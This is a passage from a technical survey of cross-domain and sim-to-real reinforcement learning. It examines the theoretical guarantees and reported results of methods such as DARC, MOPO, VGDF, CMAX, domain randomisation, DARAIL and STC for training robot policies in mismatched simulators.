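Zhang and Guo (2026), in *Bridging Dynamics Gaps via Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge for Cross-Domain Reinforcement Learning*, tested DARC with recorded demonstrations from the target domain and no other access to it. They altered the source domain by doubling gravity, lowering friction or doubling the size of the thighs. Scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert.

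On the half cheetah, DARC scored slightly higher than GAIL, which learns by imitating the demonstrations. With medium-quality demonstrations, DARC scored between 40.1 and 41.7 across the three changes, while GAIL scored between 39.0 and 40.2. Over all nine combinations of change and demonstration quality, DARC led by 1.1 to 2.6 points. In almost every case, that lead was at most about one standard deviation of DARC's own scores, so the correction added little beyond imitation.

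Zhang and Guo's own method converts each simulated transition into one that resembles the target data, then trains on the result. It beat DARC by 5.6 to 11.0 points on the half cheetah. The method also starts from a policy that imitates the demonstrations, and removing the imitation lowered its scores, so the gain isn't due to the conversion alone.

### Tests on physical robots

All the results in this section so far come from simulated targets. Guo and colleagues list the lack of a real-world test among their limitations. Lyu and colleagues' benchmark mostly introduces one kind of mismatch at a time, but they point out that a real robot may face several at once.

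Published tests of this correction on physical robots appear rare. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Dynamics-Aware Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to train skills for a real four-legged robot with a broken left hind leg. Their method, DARS, rewards the policy for reaching goals it sets itself, with no task reward, and subtracts a weighted penalty for mismatch, which two classifiers estimate as in DARC. They report that the skills learned in simulation worked well after transfer.

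This is the favourable direction again, because the leg works in the simulator but not on the robot. A policy can avoid much of the mismatch by relying less on that leg, though it still faces the smaller errors that any simulator makes about contact, friction and motors. A successful transfer suggests those smaller errors were tolerable for the skills in question.

In the other physical test, the DARA experiment described earlier, the correction helped a real four-legged robot walk further. Jinxin Liu and Donglin Wang co-wrote both studies, so the two tests are not fully independent. Walking further also shows only an improvement over no correction, which is a weaker result than near-optimality. Testing near-optimality on a physical robot would require a good estimate of the best return that robot can achieve, and getting one could take much of the real-world training that a simulator is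 supposed to save.

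## Do other penalties and training rules give better guarantees?

DARC's theorem applies only if the target optimum lies in the no-exploit set, and its penalty counts every difference between the domains, including those that don't affect the return. Penalizing the error that the mismatch causes in expected return avoids both problems. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) proved a guarantee for such a penalty in *MOPO*, a paper on model-based offline learning, where the "simulator" is a neural network fitted to a log of real transitions and the robot collects no more data. The proof works for any simulator.

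### The telescoping identity

Fix a policy π, and let v_π(s') be the average return that π goes on to earn in the target after reaching state s', including entropy bonuses. The *value error* of an action is

g_π(s, a) = Σ_{s'} [p_S(s' | s, a) − p_T(s' | s, a)] · v_π(s').

The value error is positive if the simulator sends the robot to better states than reality does. It is 8 for the shortcut, whose average reward is 9 in the simulator and 1 in reality.

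The telescoping identity says that these one-step errors add up to the whole difference in return:

J_S(π) − J_T(π) = E_S [Σ g_π(s_t, a_t)].

To prove it, let W_j be the average return when the first j transitions of an episode follow the simulator and the rest follow reality. Then W_0 is J_T(π) and W_H is J_S(π). The episodes behind W_j and W_{j+1} differ only in transition j + 1. Both follow the simulator before it and reality after it, so once they reach the next state s', the average return still to come is v_π(s'). The difference W_{j+1} − W_j is therefore the average value error at that step of a simulated episode. Adding up these differences gives W_H − W_0, which is J_S(π) − J_T(π).

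The simulation lemma also swaps one transition at a time, but it replaces each difference with its worst case, while the identity keeps the exact difference. For example, a policy that takes the shortcut with probability q has a return exactly 8q higher in the simulator than in reality.

### A penalty that makes the simulated return pessimistic

Suppose we know a penalty u(s, a) that is at least |g_π(s, a)| for every policy π. Write U(π) for the expected sum of u over a simulated episode of π, and let π̂ be the policy that maximises J_S(π) − U(π). By the identity, J_S and J_T differ by at most U for any policy, so

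J_T(π̂) ≥ J_S(π̂) − U(π̂)

≥ J_S(π*) − U(π*)

≥ J_T(π*) − 2U(π*).

The first line holds because the penalised return never exceeds the true one, and the second because π̂ maximises the penalised return. The third allows for the simulator underestimating the return of π*. The trained policy therefore loses at most twice the penalty that π* incurs.

No step requires π* to belong to a set, and the trained policy's penalty no longer appears. As in the repaired bound for DARC, any other policy, such as an existing controller, can replace π*.

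One of the two copies of U(π*) is needed only if the simulator underestimates π*, which it doesn't in the shortcut example. With u = 8 for the shortcut and 0 for the long way, the penalised values equal the true values, 1 and 6, so training finds the target optimum exactly. The theorem bounds the loss at 2 × 8 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.11, compared with 0.95 for the best of the repaired bounds on DARC.

DARC's penalty for the shortcut reaches 8 only when λ is about 4.55, which is also the weight at which DARC finds the target optimum. At λ = 1, the penalty is too small to make the corrected return pessimistic.

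### What a valid penalty has to know

The value error depends on the real dynamics and on the real value of every state, so nobody can compute it directly. Yu, Thomas and colleagues replace it with upper limits that require less knowledge. The most cautious multiplies the total variation between p_S and p_T by the range of possible returns. (Their constant is right when rewards can't be negative. If rewards run from −r_max to r_max, it should be twice as large.)

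With this choice, an error of 0.001 at every step of a 100-step episode gives a permitted loss of 9.9 out of 100, the same as the simulation lemma gives. The guarantee is better than the lemma's when the errors are uneven, because only errors on the path of π* count. In the grid world, a policy that walks around the obstacle has U = 0, so the penalised policy must do at least as well.

A second choice of penalty accounts for how far apart the simulated and real next states are. Suppose a simulated joint is off by 0.001 radians, and the value of a state changes by at most 50 points per radian of shift in that joint. The value error is then at most 0.05 points per step, or 5 over 100 steps, so the permitted loss is 10 points. Total variation and KL divergence give no useful guarantee in this case. But the limit on how fast value changes has to hold for every policy in the real domain, and when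 a robot is about to lose its balance, a tiny displacement can determine the rest of the episode. Yu, Thomas and colleagues call this kind of assumption generally impossible to verify in their setting and prefer total variation unless something is known about the task.

A penalty on the value error is zero whenever the mismatch leads to equally good states. In the two-state counterexample, action A therefore keeps its value of 10, whereas DARC subtracts 20. A penalty based on total variation lacks this advantage because it treats any wrong outcome as if it could be the worst one.

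### MOPO in practice

The algorithm that Yu, Thomas and colleagues tested does not use a valid penalty. They train seven networks on the log and keep the five that predict held-out transitions best. Each predicts a mean and a spread for the next state. The penalty is the largest predicted spread, multiplied by a weight chosen by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

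MOPO's estimated penalty still often works. In one test, the log contained data from a simulated half cheetah running, and the new task was to jump while running. MOPO's return was 4,017, more than twice that of the best episode in the log. Without the penalty, the average return was −981 and varied enormously between training runs. A penalty based on the model's true prediction error had a return of 3,819, no better than with the estimated penalty.

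On other tasks, the practical method performs worse than the theorem would guarantee. One hopper log combined data from an expert policy and a weaker one. Simple imitation of the log scored 111.9 on a scale where 100 is expert level, while MOPO scored 23.7. MBPO, the algorithm that MOPO extends, scored 56.0 without any penalty. If the penalty were valid and small on the expert's path, a well-trained policy could not do so much worse than the expert. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) observes that MOPO often fails to reach expert level even when the log contains expert data.

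The predicted spread also includes real randomness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the typical penalty in MOPO-style methods as measuring only what the model doesn't know, estimated from the disagreement between networks. Such a penalty matches the theory better, because a perfect model of a noisy robot has no value error. The original MOPO penalty deliberately covers both model error and real randomness, so it can penalise an action even when the model predicts the odds of each outcome exactly. PAR and DADiff can do the same. In the MOPO paper's comparison, a disagreement penalty did about as well as the original on two standard logs but worse on two tasks that required new behaviour, scoring 3,577 on the jumping task against the original's 4,017.

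Spread and disagreement indicate how much a learned model can be trusted, but a hand-built simulator, such as a physics engine, gives a single prediction with no measure of uncertainty. Estimating its error requires a comparison with real data.

### Filtering transitions by value

The VGDF method makes such a comparison. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* bounds a policy's drop in return on transfer by its average absolute value error, which follows from the telescoping identity. The method then tries to estimate that error one transition at a time:

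1. Train several dynamics models on the target data.
2. For each simulated transition, use these models to predict where the same action would have led in reality.
3. Estimate the value of each predicted state with the critic, and fit a bell curve to these values.
4. Keep the transition if the value of the simulated next state is likely under that curve.

VGDF keeps the best-matching 25% of each batch and does not change the rewards. In the grid world where DARC stayed stuck in a room, VGDF learned to reach the goal, because the mismatched moves led to squares of similar value.

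VGDF keeps a quarter of the simulator's transitions whether the simulator is perfect or very inaccurate. The value error of the data it keeps therefore has no set limit, and the theorem's guarantee does not carry over. VGDF also filters the data with a critic that is still being trained. If the critic wrongly gives two states the same value, VGDF will accept transitions that lead to one of them in the simulator and the other in the real domain.

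VGDF also needs a model of the target domain, but it uses the model only for single steps, so prediction errors can't build up over an episode. This is part of the reason to use VGDF rather than train the policy directly in that model.

### The bounds behind PAR and DADiff

PAR and DADiff, which subtract penalties learned from target data, come with bounds of the same type. Chen and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that for any policy π,

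J_S(π) − J_T(π) ≤ [√2 γ r_max / (1 − γ)²] · E_S [√(Σ_k KL_k)].

J is the discounted return, r_max is the largest absolute one-step reward, and KL_k is the average divergence between the two domains at the k-th denoising step of the diffusion model. E_S averages over the states and actions that π visits in the source. The proof combines the telescoping identity with Pinsker's inequality. A further term for the starting noise is zero because both domains start from the same noise.

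At γ = 0.99 the factor in front is about 14,000 r_max. No two discounted returns can differ by more than 200 r_max, so the bound is empty unless the average square root is below 0.0143. For a mismatch spread evenly over all steps, that means about 0.0002 nats per step, or an error of 2% of a standard deviation in a single Gaussian coordinate. (The paper defines J as an average per step, for which the factor is 100 times too large at this discount. The threshold is the same once the factor is corrected.)

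Splitting the transition into denoising steps can't make the bound tighter, because the divergence between two whole denoising sequences is at least as large as the divergence between the next states they produce. Any benefit of the diffusion model has to come from easier estimation.

Chen and colleagues also derive PAR's bound as the single-step case, K = 1, under PAR's assumption that representations are one-to-one. The bound has two terms, one for the divergence between representations given the next state and one for √(H_S − H_T), where H_S and H_T are the entropies of the next states in the source and the target. As printed, the second term is defined only if the simulator is at least as random as reality, because otherwise H_S − H_T is negative. The equation it comes from shows that the term isn't needed when the simulator is at least as random, but is needed as √(H_T − H_S) when reality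 is more random.

### Why a limit on the drop is not near-optimality

The theorems behind VGDF, PAR and DADiff each bound how much one policy's return drops between two domains. A small drop doesn't make the policy near-optimal, since even a robot that stands still can have one. These theorems correspond to the first line of the MOPO proof. Near-optimality also needs the second line, in which training maximises the same pessimistic return that the first line uses, and the third, which bounds how far the simulator underestimates the return of π*.

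The practical methods depart from the theory in the second line. Their bounds imply a valid penalty, but it is very large. At γ = 0.99 and a mismatch of 0.0002 nats, the penalty that follows from Pinsker's inequality is about 2r_max per step, where r_max is the largest reward the robot could earn in one step. DADiff instead subtracts the divergence itself, multiplied by a weight such as 0.5 or 5, so even an exact estimate would give a penalty of at most 0.001 points. A policy trained with the valid penalty would probably avoid every mismatch and achieve little. With the smaller penalty, the policy can learn the task, but it no longer maximises a return that the theorem shows to be pessimistic.

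### Planning around transitions known to be wrong

A robot that can act while it plans doesn't need to know the simulator's errors in advance. *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) introduced CMAX for tasks where the robot has to reach a goal at low cost and every action has a single outcome. The robot plans a path with its model, takes the first action, and compares the result with the prediction. If they differ, CMAX adds that state and action to a list of known errors, raises the cost of taking that action in that state, and plans again. It never changes the model's dynamics.

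The raised cost equals the number of states, |S|. Ordinary actions cost at most 1, so a path that avoids known errors and never repeats a state costs less than any path that includes a known error. The planner therefore uses a known error only when it has no other path.

The guarantee requires that the model always contains a path from the robot's current state to the goal that avoids every error found so far. The planner's initial estimates of the remaining cost must also be consistent and never too high. The robot then reaches the goal within |S|² steps, without being reset. If it can search the whole state space before each action, |S|(|X| + 1) steps are enough, where X is the set of state-action pairs that the model gets wrong. This second bound holds because the robot can discover at most |X| errors, and the model correctly predicts every step between discoveries. In a grid of 400 squares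 with five errors, the bound is 2,400 steps.

Vemula and colleagues also tested a version for large state spaces on a real PR2 robot. This version also treats states near a known error as suspect, and leaves small discrepancies to a low-level controller. In one task the robot had to move an object that was heavier than modeled, and in another, one of its arm joints didn't work.

CMAX guarantees that the robot reaches the goal, but not that it takes a low-cost path. Suppose an icy square makes the robot slide two squares instead of moving one. CMAX will learn to avoid the ice even if sliding is the fastest way to the goal. A follow-up, *CMAX++* (2020), replaces the raised cost with an estimate, learned from experience, of the actual cost of reaching the goal after the wrongly modelled action, so the planner can use the slide. Both methods learn from mistakes on the real robot. If one of those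 mistakes is a fall from which the robot can't get up, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Training against every target in a set

Distributionally robust training uses no penalty on mismatch and may need no real data. The engineer defines a set of possible dynamics around the simulator's, and training searches for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. If the real dynamics belong to the set, that worst-case return is a lower bound on the policy's real return, available before the robot has moved.

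The floor says less about near-optimality. Let the set contain all dynamics within total variation ρ of the simulator at every state and action, with rewards between 0 and 1, and let π̂ have the best worst case. Then

V_T(π̂) ≥ worst case of π̂ ≥ worst case of π* ≥ V_T(π*) − ρH(H − 1).

The last step applies the simulation lemma, using the fact that any two members of the set differ by at most 2ρ in total variation. If ρ equals ε_sim, the resulting bound on the loss is the same as for ordinary training in the uncorrected simulator.

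A set of the same size everywhere also doesn't account for where the simulator is accurate. The real shortcut succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9, so ρ must be at least 0.8 to include it, and the shortcut's worst case is then worth 1. But with that ρ, the long way can also fail four times out of five, even though the simulator models it perfectly, so its worst case is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The policy still prefers the long way, but by a margin of only 0.2.

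He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, also study a softer version. Instead of a fixed set, an imaginary adversary may choose any dynamics but has to pay β times their divergence from the simulator's, and this payment counts towards the policy's return. With KL divergence, the value of an action with simulated outcomes s' becomes

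−β ln E_S [exp(−v(s')/β)],

where v(s') is the robust value of the next state. With β = 1, the shortcut is worth −ln(0.9e^(−10) + 0.1) ≈ 2.30 and the long way 6, so training picks the right route. The formula mirrors the risk-seeking quantity log E[exp(R)] from DARC's derivation, with the signs reversed, and it favours caution instead of gambles. That caution has a cost. The calculation uses only the simulator, so it would give the same answer if the real shortcut also succeeded 90% of the time, and the robot would give up 3 points for nothing.

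The KL divergence here runs from target to source, the opposite direction to DARC's. In this direction, the 1% glitch that gives DARC an infinite penalty has a divergence of only 0.01 nats. But the coverage condition becomes essential, because a KL set can't include dynamics that produce outcomes the simulator never produces.

### How much simulation robust training needs

Recent theoretical work is mostly about how many simulated transitions are needed to find the robust policy. For ordinary training, *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the number at SA/((1 − γ)³ε²), ignoring logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the permitted shortfall. With 1,000 state-action pairs, γ = 0.99 and a shortfall of 1 point, this is about a billion transitions. Robust training takes no more than this when the uncertainty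 set is based on total variation, but it takes more with some other sets.

Tight bounds have been harder to find for KL sets. For learning from a fixed log, *ORVIT* (2025) cites a bound that grows as e^H, which is about 10^43 for 100 steps. The bounds are far better when the learner can query the simulator at any state, and *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, 2026) tightened them again in November. For sets of radius below 1, its upper bound improves on the best earlier one by a factor of at least the smaller of 1/(1 − γ) and 1/p, up to constants, where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the simulator. That factor is about 100 if γ is 0.99 and the rarest outcome has probability 0.001. The paper's lower bound, unlike earlier ones, covers sets of any size.

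These results assume that the learner can start the simulator in any state. He and colleagues consider a learner that has to reach each state by acting. A state may be rare in the simulator and common in the real domain, so the learner gets little practice in a state it will often face later. They measure this mismatch with the *supremal visitation ratio*, roughly how much more often a policy can visit a state under some dynamics in the set than in training. Their algorithm's regret, the total shortfall over all training episodes, grows with this ratio, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid this. If the ratio has no limit, learning can take exponentially many episodes.

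For tasks that never end, *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the number of samples needed grows as 1/ε². The result requires a sufficiently small uncertainty set and dynamics in which the robot's starting state soon stops mattering.

An engineer can usually run more simulations, but no amount of simulated data can show whether the real robot is in the set. None of these results helps with that harder problem.

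*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents DROCO, a method that also uses some real data. DROCO trains normally on logged real (target) transitions and applies the worst case only to logged simulated (source) transitions. It replaces the value of each simulated next state with the lowest value within a distance ε of that state. Suppose this neighbourhood contains every next state possible in reality, and moving one unit in state space changes the learned value by at most K. Then the learned values of the source data are never too high, and are too low by at most 2γεK/(1 − γ), compared with the values of the best policy that uses only actions found in the data.

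For the joint that is off by 0.001 radians, with K = 50 and γ = 0.99, this is 9.9 points, close to the 10 permitted by the MOPO theorem under the same assumption. If the simulator were badly wrong in a few places, a fixed neighbourhood would have to be very large. The practical algorithm therefore takes the lowest value among several predictions from models trained on the target data, so the guarantee depends on whether those predictions cover what can really happen.

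### When the real world is one of the simulators

Domain randomisation trains a policy to perform well on average over many simulators. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that this can be near-optimal without any real data if the real world is exactly one of the M simulators used in training. The policy also needs memory, so that it can work out from its first steps which world it is in.

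Suppose some policy with memory falls short of the best possible return by at most C in each of the M simulators. Ideal randomised training finds the policy with the best average return, so that policy's average shortfall is also at most C, and its shortfalls add up to at most MC. Because no shortfall can be negative, the shortfall in any one simulator, including the one that matches reality, is at most MC.

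It remains to find a policy with a small C. Chen, Hu and colleagues construct one that explores to narrow down the candidates while acting well. If the robot can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, the result is a loss of order

D√(M³ H log(MH)).

This grows more slowly than the episode length H, so the loss per step shrinks as H increases. The guarantees based on mismatch get worse with longer episodes, but here a longer episode gives the policy more time to use what it has learned about its world. The paper also shows that some growth with √H is unavoidable in general. If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one state and action, the loss grows only with powers of log H.

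The bound is still large. With M = 10, D = 10 and the hidden constant set to 1, it falls below the maximum return only after about 1.7 million steps, or nine hours at ANYmal's 50 commands a second. The condition on D also matters, because if a fall is permanent, the robot may make an irreversible mistake before it has identified which world it is in. Chen, Hu and colleagues give an example in which the loss is then proportional to H.

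Engineers usually draw parameters from continuous ranges, so the chance of drawing the exact real values is zero. The theorem for this case divides the loss by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one, and that probability falls quickly as parameters are added. The soft robotic fish had fifteen fluid coefficients, so if "close" means that each lies in the right tenth of its range, a random draw is close with probability 10^(−15).

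*Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) avoids this division by training the policy to minimise its largest shortfall over all simulators instead of the average. If some policy is within C of the best return in every simulator, the trained policy is too, however many simulators there are. The loss is again of order √H, times the square root of a measure of the family's complexity. The proof covers stable linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs, so it does not apply to a robot that falls or collides.

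Unlike this rule, ordinary robust training maximises the worst return. A world where every policy does badly can determine the worst return, but it has little effect on the largest shortfall because even the best policy does badly there.

All these theorems assume that the real world is in the family, and the usual way to make that more likely is to widen the family. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) makes the same assumption for methods that use recorded real data. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) use logged real data to decide how wide the range should be. They train several critics, widen the range in stages, and stop when the critics agree about the logged data. They support this with a proposition that any parameter outside the range shifts the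 critics' values in proportion to its distance from the range. That can't be true in general, since a parameter with no effect on the reward leaves the values unchanged. Agreement between critics is therefore useful evidence, but not proof, that the range is wide enough.

The table sets out the main theorems.

| Approach | Main assumption | Needed from the target | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's theorem | A known penalty u is at least the value error, for every policy | Enough knowledge to find u | Loss of at most 2U(π*) |
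| VGDF | None for the bound, but accurate models and critics for the method | Some live transitions | Limit on one policy's drop |
| PAR | One-to-one representations | Some live transitions | Limit on one policy's drop |
| DADiff | Both domains start denoising from the same noise | Some live transitions | Limit on one policy's drop |
| CMAX | Deterministic dynamics, and always a path to the goal free of known errors | One continuous run | Arrival within \|S\|² steps, at any cost |
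| Robust training | Real dynamics lie in the chosen set | Nothing, except to justify the set | Floor on the real return |
| DROCO | Real next states lie near simulated ones, and values are smooth | A log of transitions | Values never too high, and too low by a limited amount |
| Domain randomisation | Real world is one of M simulators, and every state can be reached from every other | Nothing, except to justify the family | Loss of order √H |
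| Smallest worst shortfall | Real world is in a family of stable linear systems | Nothing, except to justify the family | Loss of order √H |

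## What can be done when the best real-world policy fails in the simulator?

A mismatch penalty can keep a policy from exploiting the simulator's errors, but it cannot help training find the best real-world policy if that policy earns little reward in the simulator.

### Why a penalty cannot help

The latch opens in 90% of real attempts but never in the simulator. If opening it leads to a reward of 10, and the robot can instead collect a reward of 1 elsewhere, trying the latch has an expected reward of 9 in reality and 0 in the simulator. With the entropy bonus, the optimal real-world policy tries the latch in 99.97% of episodes. A policy trained in the simulator on the uncorrected reward tries it in 27%. DARC subtracts another 2.3 nats per attempt, so its policy tries the latch in 3.6% of episodes, and raising λ makes this worse.

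The same thing happens with any penalty that is zero where the domains agree and never negative on average. Such a penalty cannot raise the simulated score of π*, so any policy with no mismatch that scores higher than π* in the simulator will still score higher after the penalty.

A correction that can be positive would work in principle. The value error of trying the latch is 0 − 9 = −9, and subtracting it from the reward raises the simulated value to the true value of 9. But this requires knowing what the real robot will earn behind the latch, where the simulated robot never goes.

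Weighting transitions by p_T/p_S can help if the useful outcome is rare but possible in the simulator. Suppose the simulated latch opens once in a thousand attempts. Each success gets a weight of 900, and the weighted average is 0.001 × 900 × 10 = 9, which is correct. However, programs usually cap large weights to keep the estimate stable. With a cap of 100, the estimate falls to 1, no better than the alternative.

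### DARAIL: copying the simulated motion

Guo and colleagues built DARAIL (Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation Learning) to reproduce DARC's simulated motion under the target dynamics. It works as follows:

1. Train DARC in the source.
2. Run the finished policy in the source and record 20 trajectories, keeping only the states.
3. Run a new policy in the source, with one step in the target for every 100 source steps.
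4. Train DARC's two classifiers on these transitions, and use them to compute the weight ρ = p_T/p_S, limited to between 0.01 and 100.
5. Train a *discriminator* D, a classifier that receives a state and the next state and estimates the probability that the pair came from the new policy and not from the recordings. The new policy's simulated pairs count in proportion to ρ, so that they stand in for pairs from the target.
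6. Update the new policy with soft actor-critic on the source transitions, using a combined reward, and return to step 3.

Leaving out the actions is essential because a policy that copied DARC's actions would be the same as DARC's policy and would fail in the target in the same ways.

The combined reward is

R = −log D + ρ(r + log D) = ρr + (1 − ρ)(−log D).

The term −log D is the imitation reward, which is high when a pair of states looks like one from the recordings. If a transition is equally likely in both domains, ρ is 1 and the policy gets the ordinary reward. If the transition is nearly impossible in the target, ρ is close to 0 and the policy gets the imitation reward instead.

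Guo and colleagues compare this formula to *doubly robust* estimation, a technique that starts from an estimated reward and uses weighted data to correct its bias. The resemblance is incomplete. With exact weights and full coverage, ρ averages 1 over the simulated outcomes of an action, so the average of R is

r + E_S[−log D] − E_T[−log D].

Where the simulator and the real domain agree, the imitation reward cancels out. Where they differ, it favours actions whose simulated outcomes resemble the recordings more than their real outcomes do. This seems backwards, because the method is meant to reproduce the recordings in the real domain.

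Some of DARAIL's success may come from a simpler effect, which is that its reward discourages the policy from using a broken joint. In the half cheetah test where a joint doesn't work in the source, any command to that joint leads to a simulated transition that can't happen in the target. The weight is then near 0, and the policy receives the imitation reward, which is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 when the discriminator outputs 0.5. A good gait gives a reward of about 7 per step, so training strongly favors sending the joint no command.

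### How DARAIL scored

The table compares DARAIL's average returns in the target with those of three alternatives. "Imitation only" is DARAIL without the task reward. "Weighting" multiplies the actor and critic losses by ρ and changes no rewards. GARAT, an earlier method, alters the actions inside the simulator so that its transitions resemble the target's.

| Difference between domains | Robot | Imitation only | Weighting | GARAT | DARAIL |
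|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint broken in source | Half cheetah | 6,402 | 6,934 | 5,877 | 7,067 |
| Joint broken in source | Ant | 3,239 | 2,753 | 3,380 | 5,357 |
| Joint broken in source | Walker | 2,330 | 3,881 | 3,296 | 4,366 |
| Joint broken in source | Reacher | −13.9 | −14.1 | −14.7 | −13.7 |
| Gravity × 1.5 in target | Half cheetah | 2,666 | 3,576 | 3,825 | 4,093 |
| Gravity × 1.5 in target | Ant | 990 | 2,396 | 1,961 | 3,472 |
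| Gravity × 1.5 in target | Walker | 525 | 1,369 | 630 | 4,409 |
| Gravity × 1.5 in target | Reacher | −16.5 | −47.4 | −16.7 | −9.5 |

DARAIL has the highest average in every row, though its leads on the half cheetah and the broken reacher are within the spread between training runs. The walker under stronger gravity stands out most, because DARC's own policy earned only 257 there. DARAIL was also less sensitive than weighting to the limits on ρ.

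In 18 of 20 comparisons across all reported changes to joints, gravity and density, DARAIL earned a higher return in the target than DARC. Both exceptions involved the ant, including the test with gravity halved. In that test, DARC's policy earned only 348 in the source, so its recordings were poor examples to imitate. DARAIL earned 990 in the target, less than half of the 2,058 that DARC's policy earned without imitation.

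(For the half cheetah under halved gravity, one table gives DARAIL 5,485 and another gives 4,093. The second figure is identical to the result for stronger gravity and is probably a copying error. It matters because weighting scored 4,896.)

On the half cheetah with a joint broken in the simulator, DARAIL's imitation removed the harmful commands to that joint but did not find the better gait that uses it, which the recordings could not contain. DARAIL got a reward of 7,067 in the target, close to the 6,995 or so that DARC's policy would have got there if it had sent nothing to the joint. The target optimum, which uses the joint, got 8,543.

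### What DARAIL's error bound assumes

Guo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's loss in total reward is at most

B + ‖r‖ · [ε̂ + d_min + 2C₁ + 2W·C₂ + (6W + 1)Δ√(ln(4/δ)/(2m))].

The terms have the following meanings:

- B is the shortfall of the trained DARC policy in the source, compared with an ideal DARC policy whose entropy bonus also counts.
- ‖r‖ measures how large the coefficients have to be to build the reward function out of discriminators.
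- ε̂ is the error left by imperfect imitation training.
- d_min is the difference that would remain between the recordings and the best available imitator.
- C₁ and C₂ measure how easily the discriminators can fit random labels, on the recorded pairs and on the new policy's pairs.
- The last term covers sampling error. W is the largest possible weight, Δ is the largest output of a discriminator, and m is the number of recorded pairs.

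The sampling term alone is about 6.3 for twenty recordings of 1,000 steps (m = 20,000) with W = 100, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.05, but the distance it helps to bound can never exceed 2. Reducing the term to 2 would take about 200,000 recorded pairs. The distance also compares one pair at a time, so a bound on the return of a whole episode should probably multiply the bracket by the number of steps.

The requirement that weights never exceed W implies the coverage condition, because if p_T is at most W times p_S, every transition possible in the target must also be possible in the source. For the ant and the walker, whose source joint still works 20% of the time, the largest exact weight is 1/0.2 = 5. For the half cheetah and the reacher, whose joint never works in the source, the largest exact weight is infinite, so the theorem doesn't cover those experiments.

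A larger problem is that the proof sets to zero the difference between the real return of π* and the simulated return, including entropy, of the ideal DARC policy. Guo and colleagues justify this by saying that ideal DARC generates the real domain's optimal trajectories in the simulator, but this fails when the simulator can't produce those trajectories or makes them unrewarding.

The latch that opens once in a thousand simulated attempts is a counterexample. It meets the theorem's condition because the weights are bounded by 900. The ideal DARC policy tries the latch in 3.6% of episodes and earns about 1.12 in the source, including its entropy bonus, while the best real policy earns 9. The missing term is therefore about 7.9. Unlimited data and perfect imitation would not reduce it, because the robot almost always walks away from the latch in the demonstrations.

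Guo and colleagues present the bound as relaxing DARC's assumption about π*. The bound no longer requires π* to be in the no-exploit set, but it relies on demonstrations that are already as good as the real optimum. They partly acknowledge this limitation, noting that a very large shift may leave nothing good to imitate. The demonstrations also matter in practice. When they replaced DARC's recordings with those of a policy trained on the uncorrected source reward, the imitator fell far short of the return in its recordings.

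### Relabelling the simulator's actions

Another way to use a mismatched transition is to edit it to match the target's dynamics. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (Yan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this with two fixed logs, a large one from the source and a small one from the target. Its method, STC, keeps both states of a source transition and changes the action between them.

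Suppose a command of 1 moves a simulated joint by 0.1 radians, while the real motor is weaker and needs a command of 1.25 for the same movement. STC trains an *inverse model* on the target log to predict which action leads from s to s'. For this transition, the model should predict 1.25. Replacing the original command with this value makes the transition correct for the real robot, whereas a penalty would have discouraged a useful movement.

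The reward has to change too, if it depends on the action. STC fits a reward model to the target log and adjusts the recorded reward along its slope:

r̂ = r + α · ∇_a r(s, a) · (â − a),

where â is the new action and α is a weight chosen by hand. If the reward subtracts a tenth of the squared command, the slope at a command of 1 is −0.2. With α = 1, the adjustment is −0.2 × 0.25 = −0.05, close to the exact change of −0.056. The program also normalises and clips the slope for stability.

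The inverse model learns from little data and can be badly wrong on unfamiliar transitions. In preliminary tests, relabelling every source transition helped in some environments but did considerable harm in others. STC therefore trains a second model on the target log to predict the next state from the current state and action. STC accepts the new action only if this model's error is less than a set fraction of its error for the original action. Yan and colleagues report that STC matches or beats strong earlier methods on logs with various changes in dynamics.

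STC's test compares a correction only with the original transition, so it can accept a poor correction if the original was worse. When it rejects a correction, it keeps the original transition for training, even though its dynamics are wrong. Yan and colleagues defend this by arguing that such data may still contain useful shared behaviour.

The theory assumes that the two domains' dynamics differ by at most ε at every state and action, that the inverse model's error shifts the action distribution by at most κ, and that the reward is bounded and changes smoothly with the action. Under these assumptions, the corrected dynamics differ from those of the target log by at most κ + ε. But the dynamics already differ by at most ε before any correction, so this theorem doesn't show that relabelling brings the data closer to the target.

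The performance bound has a similar weakness. Apart from a term for the limited target log, it states that

J_C(π) − J_T(π) ≥ −γr_max(κ + ε)/(1 − γ)²,

where J_C is the discounted return under the corrected data. This limits how far the real return can exceed J_C. A guarantee for deployment needs a limit in the opposite direction, which similar arguments usually provide as well. At γ = 0.99 the bound is empty in any case unless κ + ε is below about 0.02.

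Relabelling looks well suited to the half cheetah with the dead joint. The real robot produces the simulated motion when it sends the joint a zero command, so an accurate inverse model would replace the arbitrary commands with zero. Relabelling can't help with the latch, because no action turns a recording of a closed latch into a recording of an open one.

### Moving the next state instead

BDGxRL, the method that Zhang and Guo tested against DARC on the half cheetah, changes the simulated next state and leaves the action unchanged. It needs a log of expert demonstrations from the target domain, but no rewards from that domain or live access to it.

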